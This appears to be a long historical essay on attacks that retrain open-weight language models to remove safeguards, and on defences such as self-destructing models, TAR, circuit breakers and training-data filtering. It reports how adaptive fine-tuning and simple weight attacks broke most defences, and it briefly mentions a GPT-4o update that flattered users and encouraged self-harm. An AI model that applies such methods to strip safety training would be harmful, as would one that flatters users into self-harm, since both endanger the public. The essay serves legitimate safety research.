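Other researchers wanted to limit what the holder of a model could do with it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, observed that a customer with permission to use a model could still apply it to any data. Their training method makes a model perform much worse on data outside an authorised domain. They aimed to protect the owner's property, and they tested their proof of ownership against six ways of removing watermarks. But someone worried about a model being used for weapons would also want it to work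 for approved purposes and fail for others.

The researchers wanted to protect intellectual property or stop customers from installing a sabotaged model, which gave them enough reason to study people who change weights, even without a catastrophic risk to motivate them.

### Decisions about release

OpenAI considered the same kind of attacker in 2019, when it was deciding whether to publish GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, outside partners tested how people might misuse it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four extremist ideologies and found that it could then write new propaganda for them. OpenAI discussed the staged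 release in a 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

GPT-2 had no safety training, so these testers were adding a harmful speciality rather than removing a safeguard. Otherwise the attacker is the familiar one, who has the weights and retrains the model to get harmful output. OpenAI counts as safety-motivated by the institution test, and it was considering this attacker more than four years before the fine-tuning experiments of October 2023. However, its published worries about GPT-2 were mostly about deception and abuse.

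A staged release gives the developer time to notice misuse before the last stage, but the developer can do little about misuse it discovers afterward. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's later releases. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from one website over 3 million times a month. It could have stopped offering the model, but existing copies would still have worked.

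Some arrangements fall between closed and open release, though none is ready for the largest models. A company could keep some layers on its own servers, but then the user's computer and the server must constantly exchange data, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. It could tie a model to special hardware, which few people have. Or it could publish the model in an encrypted form that still runs, but according to Casper and colleagues, existing methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than GPT-2 had.

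Companies can also lose control of weights they never meant to publish. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the first Llama model, and copies soon leaked online. Someone who steals a closed model can do the same things with it as someone who downloads an open one. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) include leaked models among those that developers should test for tampering. They cite a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, on weight theft.

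The threat these attackers pose depends partly on how capable downloadable models are. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that these models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. They also report that altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### Self-destructing models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues, 2022), from Stanford, was the first detailed attempt in this history to protect published weights against harmful retraining. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that anyone could download a large pre-trained model and adapt it for harmful uses, such as a government identifying dissidents with a language model or someone designing a nerve agent with a drug-discovery system. Existing proposals mostly restricted who could get a model. Mitchell and colleagues asked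 whether a developer could publish the weights and still make harmful adaptation difficult.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote the first version for a workshop at a machine-learning conference in the summer of 2022 and posted it publicly that November. It already contains the attacker who holds the weights, the measures of the resources an attack requires, the algorithm and the experiment. A 2023 revision cites the Llama leak and adds a discussion of ethics and limitations. The dates matter to the dispute over credit because the first version came before the leak and before ChatGPT made chatbots famous. Henderson held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy at the time.

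#### Measuring the attacker's cost

Mitchell and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the model's parameters and will try many ways of adapting them to a harmful task. They aimed to make the published model so unhelpful for that task that the attacker might as well start from scratch. They did not expect to make such adaptation impossible.

Suppose the attacker has n training examples. Let S(θ, n) be the best score on the harmful task that the attacker can reach by starting from the weights θ and trying every method they can afford. Let θ_r be random weights, which contain no knowledge at all. The attacker's gain from having the model is

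G(n) = S(θ, n) − S(θ_r, n)

An ordinary pre-trained model has a large positive gain when n is small, because it can learn a new task from a few examples. An ideal self-destructing model has an average gain of zero or less over several values of n. A gain of zero means that downloading the model saved the attacker no effort in collecting data.

If examples are cheap, even random weights will eventually learn the task, and the pre-trained model mainly saves computing. Mitchell and colleagues defined a measure for this case as well. Let C(θ, p) be the computing needed to reach performance level p from weights θ. The saving is then

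C(θ_r, p) − C(θ, p)

They left experiments on this measure to later work.

Both measures compare using the published model with starting from scratch, as Adi and colleagues' 2018 definition did. Mitchell and colleagues seem to have arrived at this comparison independently, since the reference lists in both versions of their paper include neither the watermarking papers nor *Non-Transferable Learning*. They drew instead on meta-learning and on research into removing social bias from models.

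#### The algorithm

Meta-learning usually means training a model so that it will learn new tasks quickly. Mitchell and colleagues reversed this for the harmful task. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring, needs data for one task that the model should do and one task that it should not. It repeats these steps:

1. Take the current weights θ and pick a method of fine-tuning that an attacker might use.
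2. Fine-tune a copy on the harmful task for K steps, keeping the weights θ₁, θ₂, … θ_K from along the way.
3. Measure how badly each of these versions does on fresh examples of the harmful task.
4. Measure how badly the original weights θ do on the desired task.
5. Adjust θ to make the desired task's loss smaller and the harmful task's loss after fine-tuning larger.
6. Adjust the simulated attacker's own settings, including its learning rate, to make it more effective next time.

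Step 5 moves the weights towards a solution of

minimise over θ of L_good(θ) − (1/K) × [L_harm(θ₁) + … + L_harm(θ_K)]

This resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the pixels of an image.

If a task has two possible answers, a model can get a very high loss by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker could then recover the right answers by swapping the labels. So the algorithm also finds the best simple correction to the model's outputs before measuring the harmful loss, which removes any benefit from reversing the answers.

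#### The experiment

The test used professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the "harmful" one was to identify their gender. Mitchell and colleagues said that automated detection of personal traits could help a government persecute a minority, but they chose gender identification mainly as a demonstration.

The gender identification task was at first too easy. Even a model with random weights could learn it to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, presumably by using the pronouns, so pre-training gave almost no advantage for the defence to remove. The researchers therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

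They applied 50,000 steps of the algorithm to BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters, and then attacked the resulting model. The attacker could make 50 attempts with different settings, each lasting up to 1,000 steps. To be cautious, the researchers let the attacker choose its settings using the full evaluation data, which a real attacker would probably not have. They repeated the attack six times with different samples.

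The blocked model was almost no better than random weights as a starting point for learning to identify gender, however many examples the attacker had. An older method, which removes information from a model without simulating later fine-tuning, gave no protection. Simulating 16 steps of attack during training was enough for the model to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model could still identify professions, and it learned to do so from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny. That comparison was unfair, though, because the algorithm had already trained the blocked model on that task.

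These results show that weights with the right property exist for one small model and one pair of tasks. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is well over a thousand times as large as BERT-tiny, and it writes answers, while BERT-tiny only chose between labels. The simulated and real attackers also used the same dataset. Mitchell and colleagues left it to later research to test related datasets, stronger adaptation methods, and whether people could still fine-tune a blocked model for a wide range of good purposes.

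The developer must also know each harmful task in advance and collect data for it, which may itself be dangerous. In the 2023 revision, Mitchell and colleagues added that developers might trust the mechanism too much, and said they expected attackers to find ways around it.

The comparison with random weights is also weak because it assumes that an attacker who finds one model blocked must train another from scratch, but an attacker can usually download a different pre-trained model that nobody has blocked. A self-destructing model protects the public only if it is better for the harmful task than every unprotected alternative. Several large open models already existed in 2022, and there are far more now.

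### Tampering as a way to test models

People can change a model in many ways besides fine-tuning it. Those who run models at home often quantise them, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. They may also prune a model by deleting weights that seem unimportant, or merge two models into one. Some people instead alter the activations, the numbers that pass between layers as the model runs. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that all of these changes can weaken safeguards. Several are routine, so a user could weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, for example by quantising it to fit on a laptop.

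Che and colleagues proposed testing language models by attacking their weights and activations, even if users will only be able to send prompts. Trying prompts shows only a minimum for how badly a model can behave, since somebody else may find a worse prompt. Engineers handle this kind of uncertainty in a similar way, by designing a building to withstand several times the load they expect.

They tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used eight unlearning methods to target its knowledge of dangerous biology and saved eight versions from each method. A model that other researchers had already published brought the total to 65. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five using prompts and six using tampering, then gave it a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing would score 25%.

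These are the results for the original model and four of the methods. The last column rates the model's conversation from 0 to 1.

| Model | Biology test | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
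| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering brought back most of the knowledge, although tests using only prompts would have suggested that representation rerouting had removed nearly all of it. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points. Like safety training, the methods had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it.

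TAR, the method designed to resist tampering, did hold up much better, but the model could barely hold a conversation afterwards. Che and colleagues combined the two concerns in one score:

score = (fall in biology score − fall in general ability) / (original biology score − 0.25)

The score subtracts the loss in general ability from the loss in biology performance, then divides by 0.45. A perfect method would score 1. Representation rerouting lowered biology performance by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01, which gives 0.43/0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38, which gives 0.09. The score doesn't measure resistance to attack, so a method can rank first and still fail against tampering.

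#### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

The more surprising use of tampering is to estimate how a model will respond to new prompts. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the researchers had never seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65.

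If this pattern holds, a developer that fine-tunes its own model and still cannot extract dangerous knowledge has some reason to think prompts won't extract it either. This would matter for closed models too. But the pattern has only been observed, not proven, and the exceptions show that fine-tuning does not set a strict upper limit on what prompts can extract.

The 65 models are also less varied than they might seem, because all of them come from Llama 3 and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues repeated the study on harmful requests with nine versions of Llama 3, eight trained to refuse them and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but with so few models they found no clear correlation between a model's vulnerability to tampering and its vulnerability to the five prompt attacks.

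### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff first tampered with the model to try to make it as dangerous as they could, which helped the company decide whether to release it. Eric Wallace had also led the 2019 work on nonsense strings that made GPT-2 produce racist text.

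They argued that developers of open models had been testing the wrong thing. Measuring how often the released model refuses harmful requests is of little use if attackers will retrain it. OpenAI imagines an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Most of that money would go toward teaching the model new skills, since removing its refusals costs only a few dollars.

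OpenAI's staff removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and scores on general tests stayed about the same. The staff then trained the model further in biology and computer security.

For biology, OpenAI gave the model a web browser and specialist data. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for this task.

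The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

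Training on 264 hacking exercises made little difference, partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused them. On professional-level exercises, the improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. They thought so many attempts would discourage someone trying to stay hidden on a live network, but might be practical for an attacker searching published code for flaws.

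Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and the findings contributed to the decision to publish. This reasoning compares the release with other models an attacker could download, which is a more realistic baseline than the random weights in *Self-Destructing Models*. It accounts for attackers who would simply pick another model, but it makes each release look safer the more dangerous the earlier ones were. If ten developers each publish a model that is 3 points better than the last, none has made a large difference, yet the attacker's best option has improved by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this risk and advised developers to consider absolute danger as well.

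The comparison was cautious in that OpenAI retrained its own model but not the rival open ones, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those. But the test may have fallen short of the worst case, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers can also use methods invented after the release, because the weights will still be available. The results are for a model from August 2025, so they are little guide to the risks of the much stronger open-weight models of late 2026.

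### How much resistance would be enough

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Other developers' technical reports mostly left tampering out. Developers have no standard procedure for testing it, and researchers variously measure the resources an attack needs in examples, training steps, computing or human effort.

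The choice of measure can change how strong a defence looks. Developers often report that their defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other people attack the same kind of defence, the best hold out for only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take a few minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence could withstand a hundred times as many steps as before and still be one that most individuals could afford to break.

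Data may be a bigger obstacle to attackers than computing power, as Mitchell and colleagues assumed when they measured an attacker's effort by the number of examples. OpenAI's staff remarked that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier this is. The need for data is probably a very small barrier to removing refusals and a larger one to teaching a model something it doesn't know. An attacker who can write good training data on a biological weapon already has much of the expertise that a novice would want from the model.

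## Defences built for these attackers

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a classifier for small changes to its inputs, which is little help when the attacker can type anything or retrain the model. Since early 2024, researchers have proposed dozens of defences against these stronger attackers. Several of the best known came from groups that worry about catastrophic risk. If their methods were largely new, safety researchers also contributed defence techniques, and the claim that their contribution was new threat models is too narrow.

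### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to interrupt models while they are writing harmful text. They reasoned that a model's internal state while writing such text does not depend on which attack was used, so developers can disrupt that state without anticipating the attacks. This defence closely fits the harmful-output threat model.

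The internal state here is the model's representation of a text, meaning the numbers its layers compute as they process it. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on two collections of text. One contains harmful replies, x_h, and the other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals, x_o. If r_old and r_new are the representations in the two copies, training solves

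minimise a × max(0, cos(r_old(x_h), r_new(x_h))) + b × ‖r_old(x_o) − r_new(x_o)‖

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term turns the new representation of harmful text away from the old one until the two are at right angles. The second term holds the representation of ordinary text in place. The weight a starts high and b starts at zero, and they are equal by the end of training. The treated model may begin a harmful reply, but the text should soon become incoherent.

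Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against nine kinds of attack, some of which need access to the model's internals. Averaged over these attacks and plain harmful requests, compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B. Circuit breakers barely changed either model's conversation scores. A similar model with adversarial training averaged 31.7% compliance and was noticeably worse at conversation.

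The method comes from representation engineering, which controls a model by reading and changing its representations. RMU, a close predecessor, removed hazardous knowledge by pushing the representation of dangerous text towards a fixed random direction. Zou and colleagues made a modest change to the mathematics by replacing the random direction with the right-angle condition, which needs less tuning. They also applied the method to harmful output in general.

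But Andy Zou had also led the 2023 paper that introduced representation engineering under that name, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was an author of that paper, the RMU paper and the circuit breakers paper. So the technique that circuit breakers adapt came largely from the same group of safety-linked researchers, although others were also learning to edit and steer representations at the time. Circuit breakers are probably the best counterexample to the claim that safety researchers contributed little technique. The motivation is less clear, because the work was done at Gray Swan AI, a security company, as well as at Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety.

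### Tamper-resistant training

TAR, the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, was designed for an attacker who retrains the model, whereas circuit breakers were not. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. Like the algorithm in *Self-Destructing Models*, the 2022 work on BERT-tiny, it repeatedly attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning and adjusts the original so that the safeguard would survive. In TAR's main experiments, each attack lasts 64 steps. TAR also penalises any loss of ordinary ability and any drift in the original's representations of ordinary text.

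In symbols, this is

minimise over θ of λ × [average over simulated attacks of L_safe(attack(θ))] + L_keep(θ)

L_safe is large when the safeguard has failed, L_keep is large when the model has lost ordinary abilities, and λ sets their relative weight.

The TAR paper cites the 2022 work and uses a shortcut from MAML, a 2017 meta-learning method. Calculating exactly how the end of a long attack depends on the starting weights θ takes a lot of computation, so the shortcut treats the attack's total change to the weights as a fixed amount added to θ.

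TAR's main addition was a different L_safe. The 2022 method tried to make the attacker's loss as large as possible. On a large language model, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. TAR instead rewards the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text. With this objective, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any step. TAR also worked on Llama 3 8B, roughly 2,000 times the size of BERT-tiny.

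TAR's developers measured knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for expertise useful in building weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. The last two columns are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | Original model | With TAR | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
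| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method, but the model's accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3, and 84.8% against a model with circuit breakers.

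TAR also had mixed institutional origins. Its developers came from six universities, Gray Swan, the Center for AI Safety and a small group called Lapis Labs. The Center provided much of the computing power, and the US National Science Foundation supported some of the rest.

### Latent adversarial training

Stephen Casper's group at MIT was after failures that nobody had thought to test for. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into an early part f, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a later part g, which turns that representation into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training adds the worst permitted change δ to the input x. Latent adversarial training adds it to the internal representation f(x) instead:

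minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Trainers hope that one change to an internal representation can trigger a bad behaviour that many different inputs might also trigger, so that they can suppress it without finding any of those inputs.

Casper and colleagues credit this technique to Sankaranarayanan and co-workers, who applied it to image classifiers in 2018. Several other groups had since used it to resist norm-bounded attacks with little computation. Researchers had also applied virtual adversarial training, a related method that needs no correct labels, to the word representations and attention layers of small language models. Casper and colleagues changed the purpose. They tested models on hidden backdoors and on kinds of attack absent from training, and they used language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

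The gains from latent adversarial training varied by task. On photographs, it improved a combined measure of accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On Redwood's injury data, its advantage was about 1%. In removing backdoors from Llama 2, latent training did better with one dataset and ordinary adversarial training did better with another, and some versions of both made the backdoor harder to remove.

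Casper and colleagues state that their attacker has no access to the model's internals. They attack the internals only during training, to defend the model against inputs nobody foresaw. The old technique is therefore easy to distinguish from the new threat model, which accounts for nearly all of the novelty. Casper and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for posts on the idea written between 2019 and 2022, so alignment researchers had been discussing the method for years, though the first of those posts came after the 2018 paper on image classifiers. The Center for AI Safety supplied some of the computing power.

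*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the internal changes at particular harmful behaviours. This makes the method more useful against a known danger, but gives up some of the original aim of covering unknown ones.

### Defences from academic groups

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses nearly the same formula as latent adversarial training and appeared a month earlier. The researchers noticed that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's internal response to its safety examples. They therefore looked for the worst bounded change to the representations in every layer at once, and trained the model to keep giving safe answers despite it. They compare the algorithm with Goodfellow's early attack on images and with a method for finding stable solutions in ordinary training.

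Vaccine defends against a customer who mixes harmful examples into the data for a fine-tuning service, an attack that could leave the provider liable. It lowered the rate of harmful answers by up to 9.8% compared with standard safety training, but reduced accuracy on the customer's own task by up to 1.8%.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, assumed an attacker who has the weights. They wanted to remove the information in a model that makes harmful behaviour easy to relearn. Their objective has three parts:

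minimise L(harmless text) + α × D(representations of harmful text, random noise) − β × L(harmful text)

D measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, and α and β are weights. Training preserves the model's ability on harmless text, makes it worse at predicting harmful text, and leaves as little usable structure as possible in its internal representations of harmful text. Rosati and colleagues found that the last term alone was not enough, because a model could become bad at producing harmful text while still representing it well internally.

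The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on up to 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary model's harmfulness reached 0.74, while the protected model's never rose above 0.13. Vaccine gave almost no protection against the larger attacks, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because its developers had designed it for mostly harmless data.

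Rosati and colleagues also list four conditions for a defence. It should resist attack, keep the model's abilities, work on harmful data that the defender never saw, and leave the model easy to fine-tune for harmless purposes. They had set out these conditions and defined the attacker in an earlier paper. Most of the group worked at universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, which makes this an academic contribution to both the threat model and the defence. Its stated aim looks more like that of safety work, since the paper opens with the danger that people will use open models to develop weapons.

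*SOPHON* (2024) appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major academic conference in computer security. It trains a model to do its intended task while making it hard to fine-tune for a list of restricted ones. According to the TAR paper, this extends the approach of the 2022 self-destructing models to small image classifiers and image generators. In experiments with seven restricted tasks and six model designs, fine-tuning a protected model took about as much work as training from scratch, or more. That meets the standard the 2022 work proposed, though on much smaller models than Llama 3.

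*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) has almost the same name as the 2022 paper but a harsher aim. The 2022 method was meant to leave a model unhelpful for one harmful task. The newer one, called SEAM, is meant to ruin the whole model if someone trains it to be harmful. Its central term is

minimise cos(∇L(harmful text), ∇L(harmless text))

∇L is the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. When the cosine approaches −1, the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in nearly opposite directions, so each step that makes the model better at harmful text makes it worse at harmless text. The attacker is left with either a model that refuses or one that no longer works. SEAM's developers tested several attacks designed with the defence in mind, but they left for future work the case where an attacker pursues a harmful task while deliberately protecting the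 model's other abilities.

### How the defences held up

The developers of these methods mostly reported success. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran the developers' own attacks on the published representation-noising and TAR models. The group, from Princeton and Google, included Nicholas Carlini and Peter Henderson, a co-author of the paper on self-destructing models.

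The representation-noising tests had always used the training examples in the same order, so repeating a test gave an identical result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful attack of the five left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR that its developers had reported as failed or only partly successful. In every case, the most successful attack of five raised biology accuracy above 60%, close to the original model's score.

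Averaging the results had hidden another weakness in TAR. The first version of the paper reported 28 attacks, 20 of them variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used low-rank adaptation, which needs relatively little compute and which many real attackers would choose, and it largely broke the safeguard. TAR's developers had reported those failures, but they barely changed the mean over 28 attacks. An attacker can try all 28 and keep the best result. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, down from 5,000 in the first version.

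Qi and colleagues also found that TAR training had side effects. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with garbled text. It also complied with harmful requests outside biology more often than the original model did.

Qi and colleagues' most important finding is that these defences, like ordinary safety training, had left the harmful knowledge in the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes representation noising as a shift from safe-looking outputs to eliminating the harmful information itself. But when they fine-tuned a model defended this way on 100 harmless examples, it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model also regained its biology knowledge after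 training on text unrelated to weapons.

#### A broader benchmark

Qi and colleagues studied only two defences. *TamperBench* covers more defences and searched 40 settings for every combination of model and attack. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. At least one of the nine attacks succeeded against each of the 21 models, with harmfulness reaching 0.74 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

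Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already protected, using methods that included circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. Only TAR noticeably lowered the worst result, by 0.12, but the TAR model's general-knowledge score before any attack was 0.18, against about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of that loss came from wrongly formatted answers. The benchmark's developers also built seven defences from scratch on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a serious loss of ability.

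The group behind the benchmark included FAR.AI and several universities, and the Center for AI Safety again supplied computing power. Safety-linked organisations therefore supported both some of the defences and the tests that showed their weaknesses.

#### Attackers who adapt

In May 2026, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, a group led from Ben-Gurion University, argued in *One Step to the Side* that the weakness was more fundamental than poor choices of settings. They surveyed 15 defences and sorted them by how they are supposed to work. Twelve, including Vaccine, representation noising and TAR, try to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. The other three, including SEAM, let it succeed but damage the model's other abilities.

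All 15 developers had assumed an attacker who trains only for harmfulness. Real attackers also want a model that works, so Zloczower and colleagues added this second aim to the attack. SEAM's developers had left a close variant of this attack for future work. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences, most of them on three models each. The share of harmful answers rose in every case, by 0.20 to 0.74, and general ability changed little except in one model, where it improved a lot.

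The rise for Vaccine was between 0.50 and 0.71. The smallest increases were between 0.20 and 0.42, for a defence called Booster, so some defences failed less badly than others. In one of the 16 tests, the three runs differed so much that their average is of little use.

Zloczower and colleagues write that their attack works against TAR, representation noising and SEAM, but their main experiments tested six other defences. They argue that each of the three controls only a small region of possible weights around the published model, or one expected path away from it, so an attacker can take another path. This is plausible, and the results from Princeton are consistent with it for TAR and representation noising, but for SEAM it was still a prediction.

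In the same month, researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested SEAM against simpler attacks, in which the attacker has the weights but does no fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that, against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, the success rate rose from 2% to 73% on one set of harmful requests, and from 0% to 96% and from 1% to 93% on two others. TAR resisted better, with a rise from 5% to 26% on the first set. The paper gives TAR's result on one of the other sets as 33% in one place and 77% in another, so the size of TAR's advantage there is uncertain.

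These figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, which favours the attacker. But a single variant chosen in advance succeeded on 58% of the first set against SEAM. The researchers trained their own SEAM and TAR models, so the results might differ for the originals. SEAM's developers designed it to resist fine-tuning and did not claim it would stop these attacks, but someone who has downloaded a model can use either kind.

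### Leaving the knowledge out

Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who adapts will find a way to unlock any dangerous knowledge a model still has. Developers could instead try to keep the model from learning it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project of the research nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

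The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods that developers apply after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Zloczower and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that leaving material out of training has made models substantially less useful and that attackers can teach it back. The two views may differ partly because they concern different material, since text on biological threats is a small and fairly distinct part of the web and removing it takes little else away.

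Filtering has limits even where it works. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A developer has to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training and cannot apply the method to a finished model. Filtering also suits specialised facts much better than general behaviour, because removing everything that helps a model write an insult or a fraudulent email would also leave it unable to write well. The 10,000-step result comes from the developers' own attacks, a kind of evidence that had proved too optimistic for TAR. *TamperBench* did not test filtering, since its experiments covered only defences based on refusal.

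Filtering training data, the most durable defence in this group, is one of the oldest and simplest techniques in machine learning. Researchers more recently began to treat it as protection against an attacker who has the model's weights, and to measure it by how much retraining that attacker needs. The defence owes more to this threat model than to new mathematics.

### Novelty and cost

Defenders of the technical work can reply that adapting a method to a harder attacker is itself an advance. TAR's developers, for example, found that the 2022 objective failed on a large language model, worked out how it failed and replaced it. Copying the earlier algorithm would not have produced that result, so on this view the claim undervalues what safety-linked groups did.

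The academic defences Vaccine, SOPHON and SEAM also adapt older ideas to new attackers, so they deserve the same credit. Zloczower and colleagues found that the objectives of all 15 defences fit four general formulas, with TAR and the 2022 method sharing one. This is limited evidence that the methods are alike, because a formula as broad as "simulate an attack and penalise the result" could describe a great many methods. Still, the safety-linked defences do not seem more or less inventive than the academic ones. The main exception is representation engineering, which began as a general way to understand and control models.

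A different reply is that a weak defence can still be worth having if it makes attacks harder. Qi and colleagues, who had just broken two defences, accept this in principle. They compare it with safe ratings, where a certain label means that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The label is useful because it states the limit of the safe's protection.

*TamperBench* provides some evidence for this view. It tested defences against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, after tuning them for that attack. Booster reduced one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but another model's only to 0.41. The tuned defences had almost no effect against the full-strength attack.

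When a model's weights are open, attackers choose how strong an attack to use and can fail many times. Only one of them has to succeed, because that person can publish the altered model. To be useful, a defence would have to make attacks vastly harder, and of the defences tested so far, only filtering may have come close to doing so.

A defence that makes attacks only modestly harder is worth more when the developer keeps the weights. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can limit the number of steps and screen the data, so customers may be able to mount only a weakened attack. Weak defences could also help people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes. In *TamperBench*, one Llama model protected with CRL, a descendant of circuit breakers, was almost as easy to corrupt deliberately as the original. After harmless fine-tuning, however, its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with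 0.35 for the unprotected model.

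## Who published first, and who would have been next

Scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They asked whether an invention becomes inevitable once a society has the knowledge and tools for it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have a single discoverer only because others who were close to the result stopped when they saw it in print.

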